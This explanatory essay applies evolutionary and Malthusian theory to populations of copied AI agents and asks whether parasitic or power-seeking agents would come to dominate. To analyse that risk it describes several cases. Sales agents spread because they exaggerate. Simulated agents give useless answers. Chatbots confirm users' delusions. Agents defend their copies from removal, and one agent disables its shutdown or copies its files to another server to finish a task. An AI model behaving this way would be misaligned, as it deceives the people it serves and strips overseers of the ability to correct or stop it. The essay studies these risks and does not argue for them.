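# Malthusian selection among AI agents: would parasites and power-seekers come to dominate?

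## How selection works on copied programs

Selection is change in the make-up of a population because some variants leave more copies than others. Biologists developed the idea for animals and plants, but it applies to anything that varies and leaves copies, which may include AI agents. An AI agent is a running AI system that takes actions towards a task. It consists of a model and its instructions, tools, memory and budget. Most of these are files, which cost almost nothing to copy. If people or the agents themselves copy some agents more than others, the mix in use will shift towards the kinds that spread best, whether or not anyone designed them to spread. It is not yet clear which kinds those are. Some people fear they will be parasites, which live off the people and systems around them, or power-seekers, which gather more control than their tasks need. Others point out that people still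 decide which systems to copy, or that cooperation can be more successful than exploitation.

The idea that selection acts on machines is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. The writer Samuel Butler proposed in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a June 1863 letter to The Press in Christchurch, New Zealand, that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. In *Artificial Life*, Farmer and Belin (1991) predicted that organisms designed by humans would reproduce and evolve, and would do so extremely fast because their reproduction would be partly under conscious control.

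### What an agent can pass on

A present-day agent is built around a language model, which consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers and users can change other parts of the agent without any training: its instructions, chiefly the system prompt, a text the model reads before it starts work; its tools, which are other programs it can run; and its memory, the notes it keeps from earlier tasks. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides self-modifying systems in nearly the same way, and adds architecture, which is how the components, or several whole agents, fit together.

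A change matters for selection only if it outlasts the task. *CoEvolve* (2026), a paper on improving teams of agents, describes such systems as adapting through "persistent components that survive across tasks". A trick that an agent discovers during a job is lost when the job ends unless the agent records it. If the agent writes the trick into its memory and someone copies that memory, the copy starts out knowing the trick. Researchers have built systems that each evolve one part: EvoPrompt works on prompts, AlphaEvolve on code, and others on the memory store or the division of labour within a team.

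Some of these parts are much easier to change than others. Few organisations can train a large model from scratch, but almost anyone can edit a prompt. Thousands of agents may therefore run on identical weights and differ only in the text around them. Selection among those agents can't act on the weights, even though the weights shape how they all behave. But differences in the text can be enough for selection to change a population's behaviour. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up markets of twenty language-model agents that differed only in their system prompts. They removed agents that went bankrupt and replaced them with agents running mutated copies of successful agents' prompts. Different payment rules produced populations that behaved differently, although the agents weren't told the rule and had no memory of earlier rounds.

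An agent can spread without doing any of the copying itself. The simulation in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) follows 512 users, each with a preferred model and a general direction for their assistant. Less successful users imitate more successful ones, so combinations of model and prompt spread entirely through human choice. Whole models spread in similar ways. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes model lineages, which are sets of agents that descend from one another by copying or modification and so share inherited traits. These lineages replicate through deployment, as when a company runs more instances, and through distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an older one. Lo and Zhao note that neither process requires an intention to reproduce.

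### Lewontin's three conditions

The standard test of whether selection applies to a population comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls the result perhaps the most commonly cited summary of it:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
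2. Differential fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

For AI agents, fitness means the rate at which people or programs copy a variant or keep it in use, relative to other variants.

The list includes neither genes nor life. Lewontin noted that inheritance may run through genes, the rest of the cell or culture, so long as parents and offspring are correlated. Selection can act even on bare molecules. In experiments that Lewontin recounts, Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and mutant strands that copied faster came to make up more of the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, it doubled every 2.0 minutes, against 4.1 for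 the original strand; without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minutes. Fitness therefore depends on a variant's surroundings as well as the variant itself, so an agent that spreads under one way of paying for AI services may have no advantage under another.

Selection does not require scarcity either. When two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can consume, the one that divides faster still becomes a larger share of the population, so selection can begin well before copies outgrow their resources.

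Selection also does not require intent. *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), which the population geneticist George Price wrote in about 1971 and which was published after his death, defines selection without reference to preferences or decisions. Selection occurs whenever the amounts that pass from one set to the next are non-randomly related to some property of the members, whether a drought or a shopper caused the relation. The definition therefore covers both human-controlled selection, where people set the criteria and decide what to copy, and uncontrolled selection, where copying continues without people deciding.

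Price gives the example of a prospector who picks out ore by the visible glint of gold. If silver tends to occur in the same rock, the prospector also ends up with more silver, without looking for it or being able to recognise it. Similarly, if a company keeps whichever AI sales agents close the most deals, and agents that exaggerate close more, the company selects for exaggeration. This can happen even when the company sincerely wants honest agents and firmly controls which ones it copies.

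Lewontin's principles can also hold at several levels at once, and selection at one level may oppose selection at another. In some fungi, an abnormal particle in the cell fluid multiplies at the expense of the normal kind. In the mould *Aspergillus*, one such particle would replace the normal kind entirely if cells with only the abnormal kind did not die. Both kinds persist because selection among particles favours the abnormal kind while selection among organisms favours the normal one. Agents could show the same pattern if a prompt spread from team to team inside a firm while ruining the firm.

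The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* treats a later version of Lewontin's list as a conditional statement. It describes what to expect of a population that meets the conditions, but not which populations meet them. The argument that selection will favour selfish AI agents starts from the three general conditions, but it needs much more, because they imply that a population will change without determining the direction. Predicting the direction requires knowing which traits go with more copying and how faithfully copies keep them.

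### The Price equation

Price also supplied the equation that puts those two pieces of information together. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, writes it in a form that suits programs:

$$\bar z(t+1)-\bar z(t)=\mathrm{Cov}\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\,z\right)+\sum_n x_n^{\mathrm{sel}}\,(z'_n-z_n)$$

Here $z_n$ is the value of some trait in variant $n$, and $\bar z$ is its average over the population. Variant $n$ has fitness $f_n$, and the average fitness is $\bar f$. The symbol $x_n^{\mathrm{sel}}$ stands for the share that variant $n$ would have after unequal copying if every copy were perfect, and $z'_n$ is the average trait value of variant $n$'s actual copies.

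The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when the trait makes no difference to copying. The sum is the transmission term, which measures how much copies differ from their parents, weighted by how many copies each parent leaves. Frank (2012) describes this term as a catch-all for every evolutionary process other than selection. For AI agents, it would include retraining, prompt edits, corrupted memories and deliberate redesign.

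Suppose a population has 10 deceptive agents and 90 honest ones. Users make 1.2 copies of each deceptive agent for every copy they make of each honest one, perhaps because the deceptive agents' reports look better. After one round there are 12 deceptive agents for every 90 honest ones, which raises the deceptive share from 10% to 12/102, or 11.8%. Copying was perfect, so the selection term accounts for the whole rise of 1.8 percentage points.

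Now suppose the developer retrains the copies, which turns 15% of the deceptive ones honest each round. Of the 12 deceptive copies, 1.8 become honest, which leaves 10.2 out of 102, or exactly 10%. The transmission term has cancelled the selection term. The balance is also stable, meaning that the deceptive share moves towards 10% whether it starts higher or lower.

More generally, if retraining converts a fraction $m$ of deceptive copies each round, a share $p$ becomes

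$$p'=\frac{1.2\,(1-m)\,p}{1+0.2\,p}$$

and it comes to rest at $p = 1-6m$. With 5% conversion the deceptive type settles at 70% of the population, and with 10% at 40%. Above one in six it dies out, because each deceptive agent then leaves fewer than one deceptive copy for every copy that an honest agent leaves. Modest corrections can hold a trait down, in other words, but they have to keep pace with its copying advantage, and they have to continue. If the developer stops retraining, the share starts to rise again from wherever it stands.

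Lewontin's claim that a population will change while his three conditions hold is true only if nothing in transmission cancels the effect of selection. In the example, at 15% retraining, the agents vary, deceptive ones leave more copies, and copies mostly resemble their parents, yet the population stays the same.

Some of the example's assumptions are generous. It assumes that retraining can turn deceptive agents honest but never the reverse. If even a few honest copies became deceptive each round, the deceptive type could not disappear for good. The example also fixes the advantage at 1.2 however common deception becomes, though users who meet deceptive agents every day may grow warier of them or give up checking. Lewontin thought that selection which depends on the make-up of the population is common and may even be the rule. The Price equation can accommodate all this because it only splits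 a change into two parts once the copying rates are known. It can't be used to work out the rates themselves.

Fisher's fundamental theorem, which Ronald Fisher published in 1930, covers the special case in which the trait is fitness itself and copying is perfect. Mean fitness then rises each round by the variance in fitness divided by the mean, so it can never fall.

Perfect copying is a poor model of AI systems that design their successors, which may differ most from organisms in how they change between generations. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, but Harris points out that an advanced AI might design a descendant that has little in common with it after a single generation. The transmission term could then be far larger than the selection term and could push in either direction.

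Agents can also pass on what they learn. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population might adjust after its environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviour is fixed, so the population adapts only as the few individuals that already behave well multiply. This takes arbitrarily long if they are rare enough at the start. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, so the time needed no longer depends on how rare the right behaviour was. In agent-directed evolution, each agent also generates several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best. When learning works well enough, the agent-directed population adapts fastest and the Darwinian one slowest. An agent that passes its memory to its copies is already Lamarckian, so biological rates of change are a bad guide to how much time people would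 have to notice a trait spreading.

### Three meanings of "dominate"

"Dominate" may mean that parasites or power-seekers persist as a minority nobody manages to remove, become the majority, or hold most of the resources. Evidence for one of these outcomes is often weak evidence for the others.

Under 15% retraining, the deceptive agents persist indefinitely at one in ten. In Harris's terms, a trait "prospers" if its share of the population eventually stays above some floor, and "survives" if its share keeps returning to a substantial level, however sporadically. It "takes over" only if its share tends to 100%, and "dies out" if its share tends to zero. A trait that stays at 1% therefore prospers, so proving that an unpleasant trait will prosper doesn't show that it will become common.

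Without retraining, the ratio of the same agents to honest agents grows by a fifth each round, so they pass half the population in the thirteenth round and 99% in the thirty-eighth. If a round lasts a week, they reach those shares in about three months and about nine months.

The most numerous agents need not control the most resources. In Core Wars, a game that Farmer and Belin describe, hackers write programs that compete for a computer's memory. A winning program copies itself until its pattern fills most of the memory. Every copy occupies space, so the program with the most copies nearly always holds the most memory. AI agents, however, can have very unequal budgets and permissions. If a tenth of the agents were deceptive, they would control more than half the computing budget if each had over nine times the budget of an honest agent. At the extreme, one agent that never copied itself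 could hold most of the resources, and selection would have played no part in that.

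## The Malthusian condition: when copies outgrow their resources

A population of AI agents is in the Malthusian condition when copies have multiplied until the average one earns only what it costs to run. The name comes from the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus, who argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that higher wages would not last, because better-paid workers would raise more children and the extra labour would drive wages back down. Selection also happens without this pressure, as it does among the bacteria with more broth than they can consume. But once a population reaches the Malthusian condition, an agent can no longer keep a trait that costs more than it earns, because the average agent has no surplus to cover the loss.

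### From 100 agents to 100,000

Suppose a market pays AI agents $1 million a day in total, the agents share it equally, and each costs $10 a day to run. A hundred agents would earn $10,000 a day each, so people would rush to run more. If the number doubles every week, income per agent halves every week:

| Weeks | Agents | Daily income per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $10,000 |
| 3 | 800 | $1,250 |
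| 6 | 6,400 | $156 |
| 9 | 51,200 | $19.53 |
| about 10 | 100,000 | $10 |

At 100,000 agents nobody gains by adding another, and growth stops.

Agents can compete and multiply quickly without reaching the Malthusian condition. These agents compete for the same money from the first day and double every week, but after nine weeks the average one still earns almost twice what it costs. It could spend 5% of its income on something no customer pays for, such as checking its work a second time, and still make a good profit. At 100,000 agents, the same agent earns $10 and spends 50 cents on the extra checks, which leaves $9.50 for a $10 bill, so it shuts down unless somebody covers the loss.

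If every agent ran the extra checks, the market would settle at 95,000 agents earning about $10.53 a day each, and all of them could cover their costs. If someone then introduces an agent that skips the checks, it makes 53 cents a day in profit, so its owner runs more copies. These push the average income down towards $10, where agents that do the checks lose money. So a costly trait can survive in a crowded market as long as no cheaper rival can enter.

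The rival's advantage can be very small. If a variant leaves 1% more copies per generation than the others, the ratio of its numbers to theirs grows by a factor of 1.01 each time. Going from one in a million to half the population takes

$$n=\frac{\ln(999{,}999)}{\ln(1.01)}\approx 1{,}390$$

generations. That is about 35,000 years for humans, but 27 years at one generation a week and under four years at one a day. For the first 927 generations the variant makes up less than 1% of the population, so people could easily overlook it.

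This calculation leaves out luck. If the number of copies each agent leaves varies at random, a single new agent with a 1% advantage has only about a one-in-fifty chance of founding a lasting lineage, because most small lineages die out by accident. A variant that starts with thousands of copies, say after a software update, is very unlikely to die out this way.

The example also assumes that anyone can add an agent. A company that owned all the agents would make $999,000 a day from 100 of them and nothing from 100,000, so it would stop copying long before it reached 100,000. This matters as long as most agents run on a few companies' models.

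### Hanson on copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson worked out much of this argument for human minds. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he imagines that people learn to make "uploads", computer simulations of particular human brains, before they learn to write human-level AI from scratch. A new copy needs no childhood or training, so the population can grow as fast as factories can build computers for it, provided someone pays for them.

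Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer who is neutral about having more people like herself around. She agrees to be copied if the copy would find life worth living on its wages, even after repaying a loan for its hardware. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their pay. Uploads who want more money stop copying themselves, but those content with less carry on, so wages fall to nearly the lowest that any one capable upload will accept. Many of the contract lawyers would then be copies of that one upload. The result would be the same even if most uploads rejected this reasoning, as long as the few who accept it don't conspire to keep wages up.

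Growth could stop at what Hanson calls a values limit, where almost no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage, or at a subsistence limit, where uploads couldn't cover their living costs on a lower wage. The market of 95,000 agents that all double-check their work is roughly at a values limit. Hanson expects selection to push the population from the values limit towards the subsistence limit, because uploads who accept less leave more copies and lenders will seek them out. AI agents might reach the subsistence limit faster, because an upload in Hanson's scenario has to agree to each copy, whereas the operator of an AI agent can start another whenever the new one would cover its costs.

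Hanson predicts that, over many generations, selection favours whatever gives a lineage of uploads the best long-term financial return. Uploads who copied themselves for the sake of it would become numerous for a while and then lose out, because their copies would be poor investments. Selection also removes "frills", meaning consumption that doesn't contribute proportionally to productivity, but it spares leisure that makes a worker more productive. Hanson's argument doesn't imply that the winners cheat. If honest work pays better than fraud in the long run, Malthusian pressure favours honesty and selects against fraud more strongly than a rich market would.

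Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put the idea into a standard model of economic growth:

$$Y=A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma},\qquad L=H+U$$

Output $Y$ depends on technology $A$, labour $L$, ordinary computers $M$ and all other capital $K$. Labour consists of human work $H$ and the work $U$ of machines that can replace humans. While computers are expensive, $U$ is zero and wages rise with output per person. Once machine workers are worth building, investors build them until a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of computing. The wage $w$ is then

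$$w=(I-\ln{}'P)\,P$$

where $P$ is the price of a computer, $I$ is the interest rate, and $\ln{}'P$ is the rate at which the price changes, which is negative when computers get cheaper. The right-hand side is the cost of owning a computer: the interest on its price plus the value it loses as prices fall. A machine worker therefore earns exactly what it costs, which is the Malthusian condition.

If computer prices halve every two years, so do wages. With parameter values that Hanson calls conservative, the economy goes from doubling every 16 years to every 18 months. The equations imply that the machine workforce doubles about every ten months, faster than the output it shares.

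Human wages fall too, possibly below what people need to live on, unless customers especially value services that only humans can provide. But human incomes can still rise rapidly if people keep a constant share of the capital, so the agents' owners can get richer even while the agents are in the Malthusian condition.

In a 1998 mailing-list post, Hanson pointed out that the size and cost of the hardware affect how many uploads there are at first, but not the prediction that they will earn subsistence wages. If the running cost in the worked example fell to $5, the market would support 200,000 agents, and they would still only break even.

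Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of emulated minds, or "ems", which their makers can copy and run at different speeds but can hardly redesign. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), noted that biological humans do very well in this future because they live as shareholders do today. But he objected that Hanson predicts how ems behave from how humans typically behave. If investors copy only a tiny, hand-picked group, they might well pick the most "robot-like" people. This objection is a serious problem for the book's portrait of em life, but it fits Hanson's 1994 argument, in which lenders look for people with extreme and pliable values.

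### Bostrom on what competition might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what this sort of pressure would do to the things people value. He first explains why the last two centuries seem to refute Malthus. Incomes rose because the economy grew faster than the population, which was possible because many people want fewer children than they could support and children take about fifteen years to mature. Uploads and AIs have no such delay, and Bostrom thinks an upload population could double in days or less. Even expansion into space at the speed of light would increase resources only polynomially, so unchecked copying, which is exponential, must eventually outgrow them.

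Writers disagree about how well the theory fits earlier human history. In the comments on Wei Dai's *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* (2009), a computer engineer's list of possible ways out of the Malthusian condition, Hanson cited the near-zero growth of income per head over a million years. Another commenter replied that Tuscany took until 1850 to return to its peak of 1350, and suggested that Malthusian effects matter less when there are rapid changes in war, disease and climate. Such shocks can keep a population below its limit for centuries when a generation lasts 25 years, but they would have to be far more frequent to keep agents that double every week below theirs.

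Bostrom describes two ways the pressure could leave the world without anything of value. Uploads might outsource more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules, because this is cheaper than doing everything themselves, until no conscious being is left. Or the workers might stay conscious but have time only for work, because humour, love, games and art no longer help anyone compete. Bostrom calls agents that still care about such things "eudaemonic".

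Bostrom doubts that music and humour would survive among copied minds as signs of ability that are hard to fake. Evolution has produced plenty of extravagance, and the peacock's tail persists for that reason, since only a healthy bird can bear the burden of one. But much natural display serves to attract mates, which copied minds don't need, and an auditor who can inspect a mind directly provides a signal that uses fewer resources. Some extravagant displays are also worthless in themselves, such as the public destruction of wealth by rival chiefs.

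Eudaemonic agents could lose all their resources and die out. They could also survive without declining in number while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom thinks the second outcome would be a disaster too, because other agents would use up resources that could have gone to better purposes. Someone who gives less weight to lost opportunities, and mainly wants people to survive and live well, might accept a shrinking share. Bostrom says there is no strong reason for or against treating these scenarios as the default.

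### Could agents keep their values for later?

Bostrom's eudaemonic agents lose because they spend resources on what they value as they go along, but they might postpone that spending. In an online discussion in 2026, the writer Tomás Bjartur argued that agents who care about people could, in the worst case, behave exactly like pure replicators without giving up their values. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had earlier called a similar idea the strategy-stealing assumption. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, illustrates it with a utilitarian competing against an agent that wants only paperclips. The utilitarian can do everything its rival does until it is time to use the resources.

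Wei Dai replied to Bjartur that passing such values on to the next generation may be so difficult, or take so many resources, that the agents who try will lose.

In the Price equation, the selection term is zero for a value that never affects behaviour, so selection doesn't remove copies that have lost the value. If one copy in a thousand loses it each generation and none regain it, half the lineage has lost it after 693 generations. The lineage can prevent this by testing its copies, but tests cost money, and a rival that doesn't care what its descendants want can skip them. If testing reduces copying by 1% per generation, a lineage that tests and starts with half the population falls to a 1% share in 458 generations.

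The checking could take far fewer resources than that. Bostrom points out that error-correcting codes and repeated checks could make copying mistakes negligible. But values can also change when agents learn, acquire new abilities or combine modules in ways nobody fully predicted. A lineage that refuses every upgrade it can't verify will keep its values but may fall behind. Bjartur's argument is therefore strong for agents that copy themselves unchanged and much weaker for agents that have to redesign themselves to stay competitive. None of these writers estimates how many resources the checking would take.

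Some values can't be postponed. Carlsmith notes that a good agent might refuse to lie or steal, or might need to protect frail biological humans, while its competitor does neither. An agent that wants paperclips or a long holiday can put them off while it competes, but an agent that deceives its customers in order to compete has already given up its honesty. For AI agents, at least, this is a bigger problem for Bjartur's argument than the resources that checking takes, because much of what people want from these agents is that they behave in certain ways.

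Carlsmith's hardest case is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such an agent might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. The utilitarian and the paperclip-maker would both rather avoid that waste, so they could agree to expand more slowly, but they have nothing to offer an agent that values fast expansion for its own sake.

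In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Beren (2026) responds to more pessimistic accounts by arguing that competition may also create values. Plankton live under severe Malthusian pressure in fairly uniform water, yet no single species has replaced the rest. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which other species gain by evolving ways to counter whichever one becomes common. Beren adds that human kindness and anger at cheats evolved under the same kind of pressure because groups that cooperated did better. For AI agents to evolve similar values, they would need roughly equal power, opportunities for mutual gain, and some memory of how others treated them. Their computing power would also have to be limited, since an agent that could calculate exactly when it would gain from betrayal would have no use for a general rule against it.

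The plankton are good evidence against the prediction that everything converges on one identical maximiser. They are less reassuring for anyone who wants to preserve particular values, because a diverse population may not include the traits its designers started with.

### What keeps a population out of the condition

Agents would stay profitable forever if resources grew faster than copies, but copies can multiply extremely fast. If the market in the worked example grew by 20% a week, or about 13,000-fold a year, agents that double weekly would still catch up with it in under fourteen weeks, up from ten. Dai lists unlimited growth as a possibility because people don't fully understand physics or the nature of value. Hanson answered that present-day physics is good enough to estimate how much economic value an atom could support.

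A shortage of computers wouldn't help the agents either. If there were hardware for only 5,000 agents, operators would bid up the rent to nearly $200 a day. The average agent would again earn only what it cost to run, and the surplus would go to the hardware's owners.

Enforced limits on copying can keep incomes above costs. If a government issued 50,000 free permits that nobody could sell, each agent would earn $20 a day and cost $10. Its owner could spend the surplus on having the agent double-check its work, or keep it as profit. But every unlicensed copy would also make almost $10 a day, so the better a limit protects incomes, the more it rewards evasion. Hanson expected a ban on uploads to fail for similar reasons. Without a world government or strong agreements between countries, some country would allow them, and even a world government might miss copies that people hid with cryptography.

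Hanson preferred to tax copies and compensate the people who lose out. A tax of $10 a day per agent would also hold the number at 50,000 and raise $500,000 a day, but the agents would be back at break-even. It would not help the agent that double-checks its work. Bostrom's proposal deals with that problem by taxing traits people want less of and subsidizing those they value. In the original market, a subsidy of 50 cents a day would be enough to keep a double-checking agent in business.

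Secure property protects owners more than it protects the agents that work for them. In Hanson's model it lets humans stay rich, and it would let a patient lineage keep its savings while others multiplied. Bostrom gives several reasons not to rely on it. Powerful agents may steal or change the law, and owners' values may drift over the generations. Everyone may also want eudaemonic agents to survive but leave others to pay for it. Existing property rights also don't cover resources that nobody owns yet, which would go to whoever expands fastest.

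Bostrom concludes that only a single controlling power, or "singleton", could prevent the condition indefinitely. Without one, a country that taxes its most productive agents falls behind countries that don't, so selection resumes between countries. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. Bostrom concedes that it could also become a permanent tyranny, and Carlsmith finds the necessary control frightening for similar reasons. Dai wrote the 2009 list to challenge the view that a singleton is the main alternative to a Malthusian future. In one scenario on the list, strong defences allow a nation to limit its own population safely. Hanson objected that this might keep those nations rich but would not ensure a high median income worldwide. In 2026, Dai said that most of the alternatives to a singleton were not that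 plausible or attractive.

These arguments concern the very long run. Over a few years, ordinary friction can keep a market above break-even. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024) gives the example of companies that can afford to treat their workers better than they have to because customers don't look closely at exact prices. AI tools that compare products much more closely could make this unaffordable, leaving many workers worse off while saving customers very little.

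## What counts as parasitism, selfishness and power-seeking

An agent can cover its running costs by serving its customers or by exploiting them, so competition alone doesn't determine whether the survivors will be parasites. A replicator is anything that leaves copies of itself, and a parasite is a replicator that spreads by using a host's resources or copying machinery in a way that harms the host. The host can be a human user, another agent or shared infrastructure. Selfish behaviour is broader and includes anything an agent does that increases its own propagation while harming others, with or without intent. Power-seeking is behaviour that increases an agent's control over resources, people or other systems beyond what its task needs. A parasite may have hardly any power, and an agent that takes over a company's accounts without copying itself seeks power but is not a parasite.

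### Who is the host?

A parasite differs from similar kinds of agent in that it spreads by drawing on another party and leaves that party worse off than it would be with no agent at all.

| Relation | Example | Whom the agent or text draws on | Effect on that party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite | A program that earns money on a hijacked computer and rents space for more copies | The computer's owner | Loss |
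| Mutualist | An assistant that costs $20 a month and saves its user $50 | The user | Gain |
| Harmless passenger | A joke in a system prompt that people copy along with the useful instructions | The agent that runs the prompt | Almost none |
| Free-rider | An agent that uses a shared library of tools and never adds one | The library's contributors | None, or a small loss each |
| Competitor | A translation agent that wins customers from another | Its customers, who gain | The rival loses but is not a host |

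Circumstances can change which row a case belongs in. If the joke adds ten cents a day to an agent's running costs, nobody will notice while the agent earns $1,250. In the Malthusian condition, the same ten cents puts the agent out of business, so the joke has become a parasite. A free-rider becomes a parasite when its use takes something away from the contributors, for example when thousands of agents slow down the server that holds the library.

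Competitors are easy to confuse with parasites because somebody loses in both cases. In TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it automates a task and leaves a person jobless, though it has no intent. This fits the definition of selfish behaviour, but the agent gets its resources from the employer, who benefits, so it is the worker's competitor rather than a parasite. A new bakery that takes customers from an old one is selfish in the same sense. A forecast that AI agents will be selfish is therefore not very alarming unless it includes who would lose and how.

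A computer virus is a parasite. It uses a computer's processor to copy itself, leaving the owner with a slower machine, lost data and repairs. The host can also be another program. In the artificial-life system Tierra, some programs reproduced by running other programs' copying instructions. A parasite need not evolve, however. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) treat most computer viruses as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because they copy themselves without any source of variation. But in a later exchange with blog readers, Boudry described viruses as constantly mutating. He said that after four decades they have still not taken over the internet because an entire industry hunts them.

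An assistant that makes itself hard to cancel is a mixed case. Suppose it costs $20 a month and is worth $30 a month to its user for six months, and nothing after that. After six months the user is $60 ahead. If the user then takes four months to find the cancel button, they pay $80 for nothing and end up $20 behind. If they take one month, they still end up $40 ahead, but the hidden button has kept the assistant in use at their expense. It is clearer to call the hidden button parasitic than to judge the whole assistant. An assistant that has learned its user's files and habits is also hard to leave, but only because leaving means giving up something valuable.

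Pilgrim and colleagues produced agents that charge for useless answers. In one of their simulated markets, agents earned 100 units for any answer to an arithmetic problem, right or wrong, and paid one unit for each token, or piece of a word, that they wrote. Over 25 rounds, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents whose prompts discouraged showing any working used fewer tokens and went bankrupt less often. The host here is whoever pays for the answers. The simulation had no customers who could refuse to pay, so it resembles real markets where buyers can't or don't check the work.

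The host of a companion chatbot tuned for engagement is the user, who supplies attention and usually money. If the conversations make a lonely user feel better, the relationship is mutualistic. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes the opposite case. It argues that people select AI systems for pleasing their users, and that chatbots have confirmed some users' unhealthy beliefs to the point of paranoia, psychosis or suicide. The same chatbot with the same instructions can therefore be a mutualist to one user and a parasite to another. If it persuaded users to post prompts that recreate its persona elsewhere, it would also be using them to reproduce.

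### Selfish genes and gentle dogs

The word "selfish" is ambiguous in another way, because it can describe either the thing that gets copied or the individual that carries it. The biologist Richard Dawkins called genes selfish as a metaphor, because a gene that causes more copies of itself to be made becomes common, as if it had been working towards that end. The animal that carries the gene may still behave unselfishly.

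Poodles' genes have spread around the world because poodles please people. Boudry and Friederich consider it misleading, though not strictly wrong, to say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders into copying them by producing irresistibly cute dogs, since the breeders' preferences already explain the result. Being bred to please people doesn't make the dogs domineering. Breeders with different preferences have used the same means to produce fighting dogs.

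The same holds for a system prompt that makes an agent polite, honest and easy to switch off. If people like such agents, the prompt may end up on millions of machines. It would then be a very successful replicator, even though the agents running it are not selfish. The most common prompts will be those that are good at getting copied, but this is close to a truism, and we can't infer from it how the agents treat people.

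The distinction can also give a less comforting result: agents with no instinct for self-preservation might still defend their copies against people who wanted to remove them. Bees die defending their hive because their relatives carry the same genes. Similarly, suppose a thousand agents run the same prompt, and one of them shuts down to free $10 of computing time, which the others use to earn an extra $11. A prompt that produces such sacrifices will spread faster than one that makes each agent try to preserve itself.

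Writers on AI also disagree about what makes an individual selfish. *Introduction to ML Safety*, a set of lecture slides by Hendrycks (2024), defines selfishness by behaviour, regardless of intent. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that understands its own situation selfish to the extent that its continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. The agents that Pilgrim and colleagues bred are selfish only by Hendrycks's standard, because they didn't know what the market paid for and so couldn't have been pursuing their own interest. An agent that wanted above all to survive, and served people faithfully because they keep faithful agents, would be selfish by Boudry and Friederich's standard but not by Hendrycks's.

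Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) claims that natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour. Such behaviour is not by itself evidence that agents want anything. Agents can also harm people without being selfish. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao's 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science* states a similar thesis in its title, "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous". For example, a submissive companion chatbot with no selfish motives can harm its user by agreeing with everything.

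### Two routes to power-seeking

The definition of power-seeking depends on what a task needs, which is often unclear. An agent forecasting next month's sales might ask for every record the company holds. More data would probably improve the forecast slightly, so in a sense the task needs all of it. A workable standard is whether the person who set the task would approve the request if they understood it.

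Agents could come to seek power through selection. Suppose a firm runs many agents, some of which ask for larger budgets. These agents finish more tasks, and managers copy the agents that finish the most. Eventually most of the firm's agents ask for large budgets, even if none of them has worked out that money is useful. Harris describes deception arising in the same way, because selection will favour it along with capability if deceiving human evaluators raises an AI's reproductive success.

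An agent could also seek power because it concludes that power would help it reach its goal. An agent that has to finish a report by Friday might realize that it can't if somebody shuts it down on Thursday, and disable the shutdown. The theory that very different goals all lead to such steps is called instrumental convergence. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AIs would have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their makers explicitly built them otherwise, because continuing to exist helps a system reach almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's slogan for this is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," which Boudry repeats in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

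Selection requires a population, inheritance and time. It can spread a habit among agents that don't reason, but it should favour power-seeking only where power-seekers are copied more than other agents. Instrumental convergence could appear in the first agent of its kind, provided that agent has a goal and enough foresight to see what would help achieve it. It should weaken if the agent learns that a shutdown won't affect its goal.

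If a laboratory catches an agent copying its files to another server to finish a task, that supports instrumental convergence. It doesn't show that such agents will become more common, because the laboratory may delete the agent and its descendants. The spread of terse, inaccurate prompts in Pilgrim's market is good evidence that selection can act on agents, but it doesn't show that a capable agent would decide to resist shutdown. A survey that found power-seeking in most deployed agents wouldn't show whether selection or instrumental convergence had produced it. We would also need to know whether the agents that sought more power had left more copies, and whether they still sought it when it didn't help with the task.

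Hendrycks's slides conflate the two routes, reasoning and selection, when they call self-preservation, deception and power-seeking "instrumentally useful for information propagation". A trait can help its bearer propagate without the bearer having propagation as a goal, as thorns do for roses. The two routes can also reinforce each other. An agent might reason its way to seizing a larger budget, earn more with it, and get copied as a result, so that selection spreads a behaviour that reasoning produced.

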